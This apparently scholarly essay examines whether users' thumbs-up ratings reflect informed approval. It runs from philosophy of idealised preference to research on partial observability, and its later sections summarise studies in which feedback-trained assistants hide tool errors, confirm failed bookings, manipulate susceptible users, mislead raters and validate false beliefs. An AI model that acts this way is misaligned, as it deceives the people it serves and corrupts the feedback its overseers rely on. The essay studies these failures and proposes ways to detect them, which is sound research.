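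David Sobel's "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) concerns knowledge that people get only by living through something. To compare a freelance life with a salaried one, the bookkeeper seems to need to know what living each is like. But ten years of setting her own hours would change how an office felt to her, so she couldn't also judge the office as someone who had never left one. Sobel considers letting a person live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. He doubts that she could then judge those lives reliably. He also worries that a vastly better-informed self might feel something like pity for the actual self's life and therefore be a poor adviser.

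Connie Rosati raised a related objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). A person's character affects which facts she responds to and how, and learning enough facts would change it. The fully informed bookkeeper might be more cautious or more cynical than the actual one, who may then have no reason to care what such a different person would have approved.

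Defenders can reply that Railton's adviser only has to take the actual self's tastes into account, not share them. This deals with simple cases like Lonnie's, but the adviser still has to care about the actual self in some way, and Rosati argues that information could change that concern too. Her "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996) offers a more modest test. Roughly, an idealised judgement counts only if the actual person, when calm and thinking clearly, would care about what she would want under the idealised conditions. A developer can approximate this test by asking users whether they would have wanted to know a given fact before rating.

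David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges the whole approach by asking why anyone who thinks that wanting makes things good should correct people's actual wants at all. Sobel, although a critic of full information, answered in "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) that information lets people respond to an option as it is and not as they wrongly imagine it, so the correction serves their own concern. That seems right for ratings, since the bookkeeper approved of what she took to be sound advice from something that had read her contract.

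Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strong against a standard that requires *all* the facts. They are much weaker against one that adds two contract terms, because the bookkeeper can learn those in a minute without living another life or becoming someone else. Velleman's objection still applies to a single fact, but a developer can try several wordings and see whether approval changes.

### The economists' rule for excluding mistakes

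Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted a standard that relied on people's choices and did without an imaginary informed self. In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009) they describe each choice by two things: the set of available options, $X$, and an *ancillary condition*, $d$, which is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the analyst does not treat as part of what the person gets. The order of the options is an example. Write $C(X,d)$ for what the person would choose. Then option $a$ is unambiguously better than option $b$ for her if she never chooses $b$ when $a$ is available:

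$$a\,P^*\,b \iff b\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every }(X,d)\in\mathcal{G}^*\text{ that offers both}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}^*$ is the collection of choice situations that the analyst accepts as evidence of welfare.

Suppose the bookkeeper can choose between the cheerful answer she got and a fuller answer that is equally warm but explains the two contract terms. She picks the cheerful one before she understands her contract and the fuller one afterwards. If $\mathcal{G}^*$ contains both situations, neither answer is unambiguously better, so the rule doesn't rank them. If the analyst removes the situation in which she misunderstood the contract, the rule ranks the fuller answer higher, so the analyst needs to justify removing it.

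Bernheim and Rangel require evidence about how a person took in or processed the facts before they call a choice a mistake. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. These pedestrians want to cross safely but their attention lapses, so we can call their choice a mistake without a theory of the good life.

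Bernheim later made the requirement more explicit in "The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly" (2016). A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and would have chosen another available option had she understood them. A short quiz could show that the bookkeeper thought the bonus was already hers, and letting her choose again after she learns otherwise could show that she prefers the fuller answer. An accountant's opinion that she is foolish to resign doesn't show that she made a mistake. If she knew about the $18,000 and hated her job enough to give up the money, her rating is still valid.

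This standard is demanding, and it is good protection against developers discarding inconvenient ratings. But it has gaps. A user who gives a thumbs up is rating one answer rather than choosing between two. And if every recorded situation involves the same misunderstanding, the choices will be consistent with one another, and only outside evidence can reveal the problem.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They argue that a theory built on preferences alone can't determine what counts as "full information" or which conditions are ancillary, so anyone who corrects preferences is using outside judgements about what matters. They are right, because even choosing to tell the bookkeeper about her bonus rather than the history of bookkeeping assumes that money matters to her decision.

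### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Both companies have adopted standards that resemble these accounts, as guidance for their assistants' behavior rather than as rules for scoring ratings. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to attend to users' immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term flourishing. It describes acceptable reliance as the kind that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help.

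Askell and Carlsmith also set limits. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life, and it should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants. The cheerful answer to the bookkeeper fails by this standard because it neglected her goal of making a living. Refusing to discuss resigning would fail too. But they don't say how much reflection is enough or which facts it should include, so their text isn't enough to determine whether a particular rating is misleading. They also want people to leave conversations "feeling better off", and the bookkeeper did.

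OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly face situations their instructions don't address, so they need to understand people's intentions and values. One of the five values in the new text is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

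The new Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also distinguishes approval from informed approval. OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. Its model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. It may then raise those considerations, for example when a user is about to send an angry email. But the decision remains the user's, and the model should not treat even a confident prediction of it as the decision itself.

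That last rule is awkward for training on estimates of informed approval, because such an estimate predicts what the user would decide. I think the training can still follow the rule if the estimate is about the assistant's answer. For example, rewarding the assistant for mentioning the bonus leaves the bookkeeper to decide for herself whether to stay. But OpenAI's rule forbids rewarding it for getting her to stay because a model predicts that she would thank it later.

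Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave more than how they behave now. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report, OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them on it.

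### Preferences as evidence of values

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers should not aim at preferences, even corrected ones. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often on the spot, and the results vary with the context and change over time. This makes preferences imperfect evidence of what someone values. A single score also hides that people may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another, such as the bookkeeper's security against her independence.

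A small calculation shows how weak the evidence from one rating can be. Suppose that leaving ten weeks early is worth $v$ dollars to the bookkeeper, that she thinks there is a probability $p$ that resigning now will cost her the bonus, and that she approves of the advice whenever she expects to gain from it:

$$v-18{,}000\,p>0$$

When she believes the bonus is safe, $p=0$, and she approves if $v$ is above zero. Once she has read the contract, $p=1$, and she approves only if $v$ is above 18,000. The developer therefore can't tell from her original thumbs up whether she would pay $500 or $50,000 to get out. Tan and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even a preference for simpler explanations can't separate sensible accounts of human behaviour from absurd ones that fit equally well, including the hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate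 their own preferences.

Tan and colleagues propose instead that an assistant should meet the standards appropriate to its role, as a good professional does, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A competent careers adviser who had been handed the contract would have mentioned the bonus, so the cheerful answer was bad whether or not the bookkeeper ever finds out. One advantage of this approach is that the developer doesn't need to predict her reaction. But a good adviser also has to learn what the client cares about, and the bookkeeper's own judgement, once she knows the terms, is some of the best evidence of that. Informed approval is therefore less central under the role-based standard, but still necessary.

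Edelman and colleagues want to change how developers represent values. They argue that a preference ordering treats an impulse purchase, an addiction and a deep commitment alike, and doesn't record why someone ranks one thing above another. They also criticize written documents such as constitutions and the Model Spec, because plain text has no agreed structure for distinguishing a value from a slogan. Their alternative, *thick models of value*, would separate enduring values from passing wants, record how values support one another, and help distinguish a change of mind the person would endorse from one caused by pressure or manipulation.

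A thick record of the bookkeeper's rating might say that she values independence because it would give her evenings with her children. That would be far more useful than a 1, because a developer could see from it that the client clause matters a great deal. A freelancer who has to find all new clients may have no free evenings for a year. But somebody has to decide what counts as an enduring value. Edelman and colleagues also describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

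### What people say they want and what they reward

An easier way to find out what users value would be to ask them. Two studies from 2026 compared people's descriptions of their preferences with their ratings or choices.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how important seven qualities were to them in an AI's responses, then talked to several models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so Chen and colleagues could compare each person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt.

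Participants gave "factual and informative" an average importance of 89 out of 100, but the strongest predictor of their ratings was response length, which the survey never mentioned. Other measured features being equal, a response one standard deviation longer than competing responses got about 5.6 more points, while the same increase in relevance to the prompt added 3.7. Refusals and disclaimers lost points, and cautionary phrases made almost no difference.

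People who ranked a quality higher than others did were not detectably more generous to responses that scored well on a text measure of it. But their stated priorities did relate to which models they favoured when Chen and colleagues instead measured a quality by how other participants perceived each model. People who cared relatively more about creativity, for example, tended to favour models that others found creative. This link disappeared when the researchers matched each priority to the wrong quality, so it wasn't just that everyone liked the better models.

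The results on factuality are the most relevant to uninformed approval. Participants saw longer responses as more factual, but the number of names and figures per hundred words made little difference. Perhaps people sincerely want accuracy but can't check it, so they use length as a rough guide. The problem would then be poor information rather than bad values. The study can't confirm this, because nobody independently checked whether the responses were correct, and the models date from 2023.

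Adding people's stated priorities also did not detectably improve a model that ignored individual differences, which put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order. Specific comments were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight in their ratings. A developer will probably learn more by asking a user about a particular missing fact than by asking whether the user values accuracy.

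Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested people's descriptions of themselves when nothing relevant was hidden from them. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with prizes and odds stated, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's past choices and another copy only the written instructions. Each copy then predicted the same person's choices in 13 new pairs.

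The copy with past choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with instructions 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the participant got 65%, so neither kind of information helped a great deal. Two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the written instructions. The instructions seem to have been the weak point, since an agent using a description that Claude wrote from a participant's choices got 73%.

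Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Of those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked that agent, which is not reliably different from chance. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that users know how best to convey their preferences.

The small advantage for choices doesn't carry over to satisfaction ratings. Ellis and Huang's participants could see the odds and prizes, whereas the bookkeeper could not have picked out the bonus from an answer that never mentioned it. The lottery results do suggest that when a user changes a rating after learning a fact, the fact may not be the reason. Even with full information and a record of similar choices, the agent got about one choice in four wrong, and nearly one in three on the hardest lotteries. Some of these errors are surely the agent's own, but others probably arose because people choose inconsistently when the options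 are close.

### A definition that a developer can measure

For the purpose of judging ratings, informed approval can mean something much narrower than any of the philosophers had in mind. It is the verdict that the same user, with the same values, would give on the same answer after learning certain named facts. Write $F$ for those facts and $A(x,y\mid F)$ for the share of users who approve of answer $y$ to conversation $x$ once they know them. Write $A(x,y\mid\varnothing)$ for the share who approve when asked again with nothing new. The effect of the missing facts is then

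$$\Delta_F=A(x,y\mid\varnothing)-A(x,y\mid F)$$

Suppose 85% of people in the bookkeeper's position first tap thumbs up. The developer randomly splits a large sample of such people into two groups and asks everyone to rate the answer again. In the group that gets no new information, 78% approve, compared with 41% in the group that learns about the bonus and the client clause. Learning those facts therefore lowers approval by 37 points, since seven points of the 44-point drop from the first rating would have occurred anyway.

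The facts in $F$ have to be true, checkable and fixed in advance. "Resigning this week forfeits the bonus" qualifies, but "resigning this week is rash" is a judgment, and including it would just be telling users what to think. The list also has to include relevant facts that support the answer. If freelance bookkeepers in her town earn a third more than salaried ones, omitting that would bias the result just as omitting the bonus would. Someone still has to choose the facts, so Edelman and colleagues' objection remains, but publishing the list at least lets others dispute the choice.

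The developer should also say whether $F$ includes how things turned out. A user who learns only that her first client went bankrupt may blame an answer that was sensible when she got it.

It is harder to verify that people's values have stayed the same. A developer can ask people what they want from the decision before and after they learn the facts, and report separately on those whose aims have changed. When the facts are two contract terms, few people's aims should change. The definition also holds the available options fixed, so a developer using it won't detect an *adaptive preference*, where someone has come to be content with little because little was available.

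The bookkeeper's rating of the answer is separate from her decision about the job. She may learn about the $18,000, still resign this week, and withdraw her thumbs up because the assistant had her contract and didn't mention the money.

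## Finding ratings given without the relevant facts

The bookkeeper could have reread her own contract, but users of an assistant that searches the web, runs code or fills in forms often have no similar way to check. Most of the work happens out of their sight, and they rate the message that comes back. Researchers call this *partial observability*, meaning that the rater sees only part of what the assistant did or what resulted.

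The problem is older than chatbots. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts a case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged how well it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, so the judges approved and rewarded the wrong movement.

### Rating a believed outcome

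Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave this problem a mathematical form. Write $\tau$ for everything that happened during a task, $O(\tau)$ for the part the rater sees, and $G(\tau)$ for how good the whole of it really was for the rater. The rater has to guess the rest. Write $B(\tau'\mid o)$ for the probability that a rater who sees $o$ gives to the possibility that $\tau'$ is what happened. The rater then judges the task by its believed value:

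$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B\big(\tau'\mid O(\tau)\big)\,G(\tau')$$

A reward model fitted to such a rater's comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant. Training therefore maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, when the developer wanted to maximise the average of the true values, $J(\pi)$. The rater in this model is honest and wants the right things, so all of the error comes from the rater's guess about what happened.

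Suppose two policies cancel unwanted subscriptions for users. Policy X really cancels half of them, but its reports look successful 90% of the time. Policy Y cancels 70% and says so when it fails. Count a success as +1 and a failure as −1, and suppose that users believe the reports. Their average ratings are then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(X)=0.9-0.1=0.8,\qquad J_{\text{obs}}(Y)=0.7-0.3=0.4$$

The true values are $0.5-0.5=0$ for X and $0.7-0.3=0.4$ for Y. Training on the ratings selects X, and when next month's card statement arrives, four users in ten find a charge they thought they had stopped.

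More suspicious users would not fix this. Suppose they distrust reports that look successful and give them some lower score $v$. Policy X then averages $0.9v-0.1$ and policy Y averages $0.7v-0.3$, so X leads by $0.2(v+1)$, which is positive as long as users rate an apparent success above an admitted failure. Suspicion lowers both averages but never puts Y ahead, because users cannot tell Y's real cancellations from X's false ones.

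Users could rank the two policies correctly only if they knew which one they were dealing with. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give correct ratings on average, even without seeing anything, but they call this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues distinguish the overestimation error, $E^+$, which is the amount by which a task looks better than it was, from the underestimation error, $E^-$, which is the amount by which it looks worse. When one is positive, the other is zero. A bar over either symbol denotes its average over everything a policy does.

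*Deceptive inflation* means that a policy has both a higher average overestimation, $\bar E^+$, and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than some reference policy. The policy looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Policy X meets this definition relative to Y. In 40% of tasks, users credit X with +1 when the true value is −1, so X's average overestimation is 0.8, while Y's is zero.

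A policy shows *overjustification* when it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower true value $J$ than the reference. It gives raters a more accurate picture of its good work, but sacrifices too much true value to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week.

Their main theorem says that partial observability leads to at least one of these. Suppose the policy that the ratings favour, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, is not truly the best, and the truly best policy, $\pi^*$, is not the one that the ratings favour. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The reason takes only a few lines. By definition,

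$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

The favoured policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the favoured policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation with a higher rating is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true value is overjustification.

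*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality, in which a worse policy can win only if its extra evaluation error is at least as large as its loss in true value. X meets this condition because its extra error is 0.8 and its true value is only 0.4 lower than Y's.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, the user's beliefs determine which failure appears. An assistant installs software and can send error messages somewhere the user never looks. A user who sees no message doesn't know whether the assistant left the package alone or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. Suppose an untouched system is worth 0, a reported failure −1 and a hidden failure −2, because hidden faults take longer to find (the numbers are invented). If the user thinks there is a chance $h$ that silence hides a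 failure, they score silence at $-2h$. This is higher than the −1 for a reported failure whenever $h$ is below one half, so training favours hiding errors unless users are quite suspicious.

Suspicion can also make the assistant's behaviour worse. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message. If users suspect that silence means the assistant skipped the job, training favours a long log that they would rather not read, but if they trust silence too much, it favours skipping the job. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated rater, behaviour switched at the predicted level of suspicion in every hidden-error case and all but four of the logging cases.

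The theorem applies when the same events always look the same to the rater, the developer has unlimited comparisons, and training finds the policy that scores highest on the measure being optimized. It also assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which allows for random errors, and that their beliefs depend only on what they see. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions about raters optimistic and expect real raters to cause at least as much trouble. The theorem doesn't give the size of the harm. Overestimation also doesn't prove that training went wrong, since even the truly best policy can look better than it is.

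### If the developer knows what raters believe

A developer who knew users' beliefs could try to infer what they value from their ratings. Lang and colleagues show that this works in some cases, but that in others even unlimited data isn't enough.

Users' values are hard to recover from their ratings because users who can't see which outcome occurred rate the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose users think that one in ten successful-looking reports hides a failure. If they value a real success at 1 and a hidden failure at −1, they rate such a report $0.9-0.1=0.8$. Users who valued both outcomes at 0.8 would give it the same rating. The developer can't tell from these ratings whether users mind hidden failures at all, and if a policy is trained on the assumption that users value both outcomes equally, the training won't discourage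 hidden failures. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the range of values that fit the ratings equally well.

They tested the correction on four versions of the installation tasks. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. They also proved that without ambiguity, small mistakes about users' beliefs lead only to small mistakes about their values.

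That is encouraging for toy problems, but in practice nobody has a table of what each user believes about each unseen step. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that modelling these beliefs precisely is unrealistic. Checking whether a subscription was cancelled, for example, is much easier than modelling what the user believes about it.

### Simulated users and failed bookings

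Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and ran repeated rounds of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation.

The four settings were conversations with a chatbot therapist, help with bookings, advice on whether to do something risky, and political questions. The booking setting is the closest to Lang and colleagues' model. A user asked for a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant lower when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often confirmed bookings that had failed. In other conversations it cast doubt on the trip or carried on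 as if the tool had never been called.

In the other settings, the model learned to support harmful wishes, leave out the drawbacks of risky choices and agree with users' politics. It did so within a few rounds, even though the ratings conflicted with its safety training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

Williams and colleagues first simulated only users whose ratings the assistant could exploit. They then made the therapy setting less extreme by making only 2% of users exploitable, with hints of this in those users' background descriptions. The assistant learned to treat those users badly and the other 98% well.

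So few susceptible users are enough because the formula for the optimal policy sets the probabilities for each conversation $x$ separately. If the text of a conversation reveals what kind of user is present, ratings from other kinds of user offer little protection. Without such a clue, a reply that earned +1 from 2% of users and −1 from the rest would average −0.96, and training would drop it. No susceptible minority is needed when a tool failure is hidden, because no user can see the error.

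Williams and colleagues also tried using another language model to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This reduced the bad behaviour in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking in subtler ways that the filter tended to miss. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to improve behaviour in the therapy setting, though it raised the model's scores on public safety tests. Those tests had barely detected the problem, and they did not detect it at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

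These results are now two years old, and the ratings did not come from real people. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic. The experiments show that training can lead a model to find and exploit such ratings, but they don't measure how often real users give them. The effect was much smaller in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), where feedback from a 10% biased user population raised a model's deception rate from about 27% to 30.5%, and feedback from a 50% biased one raised it to 33.5%.

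### Persuasive wrong answers

A rater can also have every relevant fact on the screen but too little time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Thirty-five experienced readers, with a long story in front of them, had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about it. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

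The models were small, with about seven billion parameters. For the stories, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in training, one built from judgements of similar answers and one from general preferences collected on LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
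|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The judges were making an effort, with readers using their full three minutes in both cases and students spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model was better at inventing evidence and at keeping its arguments consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the judges' own tests.

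Approval therefore gave Wen and colleagues weaker evidence than before that an answer was right. Suppose that an answer about a story has a 50% chance of being right and, generously, that readers accept every right answer. If they also accept 41% of wrong answers, approval raises the chance that the answer is right to $1/1.41$, or 71%. If they accept 65.1% of wrong answers, approval raises it to only 61%.

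There is serious doubt about how much of this comes from ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the stories were never given the stories, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. The model in training was given only the opening of each story, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to work out the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to check whether its answers were correct.

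Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the missing text again but kept their other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore can't be the only cause of the original result. They reran one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

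Chandna and colleagues reasonably regard the limits as bugs. Wen and colleagues told them the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long documents either, but the original article doesn't mention this. The 24-point rise is therefore poor evidence about well-run training on annotators' judgements. It is still a fair illustration of partial observability, since a reward model without access to the story can only reward what sounds right. The corrected run is good news for developers, because giving the grader the facts made honest answers the easiest way to score well.

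Chandna and colleagues say that training on users' ratings has already encouraged misleading answers in products.

### Whether users learn to distrust a bad assistant

Users may stop believing an assistant that keeps misleading them, and their later ratings would then correct the early ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four experiments.

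Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The assistant was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues measured how often the participant switched to its answer.

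| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Persuaded by an assistant that had been right four times | Persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback on results, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the ten-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. The first two experiments used questions on which participants were unsure of their answers, so many would have switched anyway. In the third, the assistant argued against the correct answer that each participant had given with the most confidence, 95% on average. Without feedback, nearly half still gave in to an assistant that had been wrong every time.

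Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, which compared AI advisers with human ones, participants who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation came to agree with it 83% of the time. Bad results reduced trust in an AI adviser only after participants learned about them.

In the second experiment, participants followed the unreliable assistant as often as the reliable one, but guessed that it made more errors (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). An explicit rating may therefore reflect some doubt that behavioural measures such as return rate would miss entirely. The one-point difference is small, though, given that the unreliable assistant had been wrong every time.

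Jones and colleagues studied short conversations in a single session and didn't pay participants for accuracy. Their assistant was also told to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. People who use an assistant for months may learn more from small clues. Still, policy X's users are in a similar position to the participants without feedback, at least until the card statement arrives, so a developer shouldn't count on their ratings becoming more accurate without help.

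### Signs that raters lacked the facts

Hidden tool actions are the easiest case, because the developer usually has the log that the user never saw. A program can pick out every conversation in which a tool returned an error, the final message reported success and the user tapped thumbs up. For failures that leave no error, someone has to check the result, but a small sample can be enough to reveal the problem. Of every 90 reports from policy X that look successful, 40 are false, so the chance that ten picked at random are all genuine is $(5/9)^{10}$, about 0.3%.

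Random checks often miss behaviour aimed at a few users. If 2% of conversations are affected, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of the affected ones. Williams and colleagues' results suggest looking most closely at conversations that resemble those in the training data, especially highly rated ones in which the user seems dependent on the assistant or easily led.

The log also helps with overjustification. If highly rated answers increasingly include long accounts of the work, the developer can compare those accounts with shorter reports of the same actions. If the booking system issued its own receipt, users could confirm a booking quickly, and the assistant would gain little by padding its account.

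Some claims can't be checked against a log. An answer may rest on a document too long for the user to read, a source they can't open or a calculation they can't follow. In these cases, the developer can take questions with known answers and compare how often users approve of right and wrong replies. If users approve of 80% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones, a thumbs up is almost no evidence of accuracy on that kind of question, and collecting more ratings won't change that. The ratings may still reflect clarity or tone. The developer should repeat the comparison after each round of training, because training on approval can teach the assistant to win approval for wrong answers, even from raters who were once fairly reliable.

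Timestamps can show that a user rated advice before its results were known. The traveller rated her visa answer three weeks before she reached the airport, so her rating can't have reflected what happened there. Advice on taxes, diets and job applications has the same delay between rating and result. Jones and colleagues add that results may never arrive, as with many historical or personal questions, and that those that do arrive often have several causes. A rejected applicant, for example, can't tell whether the covering letter was to blame. Delay can mislead even users who saw everything the assistant did, so *RLHS* (2025), which proposes training on hindsight ratings, distinguishes a user's wrong prediction from partial observability.

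Raters who are judging outside their expertise are harder to spot, because people mostly consult an assistant about things they don't know. The wording of a question gives some clues, such as a request to explain a basic term. A user's claim to know the subject is only weak evidence that their rating is informed. Jones and colleagues found that participants who rated themselves as more expert answered more questions correctly on their own, but the assistant persuaded them just as easily as it did the others. Even when participants were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers to these deliberately difficult questions were wrong.

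None of these signs shows that a particular rating is mistaken. Policy Y's users can't see its work either, but they are right to approve in the 70% of cases where it cancels the subscription. If a developer threw out every rating of unseen work, Y would lose this deserved approval along with X's undeserved approval. Checking whether the subscriptions were cancelled would let the developer remove only the undeserved approval.

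## Finding approval of answers that confirm a mistaken view

A log of the assistant's actions doesn't help when the user has read the whole answer and likes it because it agrees with her. Suppose the bookkeeper describes the quarrel with her manager and asks whether she was in the right. The assistant replies that the manager is a bully and that she was right to walk out of the meeting, and she taps thumbs up. She told the story from her own side and already believed the conclusion, so the answer looked correct to her even though she had no good reason yet to think it was.

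Ratings like hers favour agreement even if users are usually right. Suppose users hold a view with confidence $c$ and are right in a share $t$ of cases, and that the chance of a thumbs up equals the probability they give to the answer being true. An assistant that always agrees gets approval $c$. An assistant that always tells the truth gets $c$ when the user is right and $1-c$ when the user is wrong. The gap between them is

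$$c-\big[tc+(1-t)(1-c)\big]=(1-t)(2c-1)$$

If users are 80% confident in their views and right 80% of the time, an assistant that always agrees with them gets 80% approval and a truthful one gets 68%, even though these users aren't overconfident. The formula leaves out persuasion. A good correction can change a user's mind and earn approval, so the size of the problem depends on how real people react to corrections.

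### Distortion in 1.5 million conversations

The best evidence from real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. In *reality distortion*, the user comes to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms a suspicion without evidence. In *value judgement distortion*, the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person. In *action distortion*, the user hands over decisions that ought to express their own values, such as how to word a message ending a relationship.

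Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with little relevance to distortion, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each of the remaining 110,000 or so from "none" to "severe" on all three kinds of distortion. A transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they did afterwards, so the grades measure the *potential* for distortion. Sharma and colleagues searched separately for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

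Anthropic estimates that severe potential was rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential occurred in one conversation in 50 to 70 for each kind. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common than average in conversations on personal topics. It occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

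Reality distortion mostly came from Claude validating what the user already thought, and seldom from Claude inventing facts. It was most often about what another person thought or felt. The bookkeeper's question about her manager is typical. Users usually asked for the validation and then built on it.

These rates are rough. To check the classifier, one person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three distortions and four risk factors such as emotional attachment. Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is respectable, but when severe cases are rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate their count. If Opus had wrongly marked seven in every 1,000 screened conversations as severe, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion it reported.

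### Which mistakes users regret

Anthropic keeps conversations for longer if users have rated them. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, and applied the same classifiers. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion did better than average, whichever of the three kinds it was. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. But where there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, the share of thumbs up was well below average. (The value-judgement result is the shakiest, since Sharma and colleagues had no confirmed example on which to test that classifier.)

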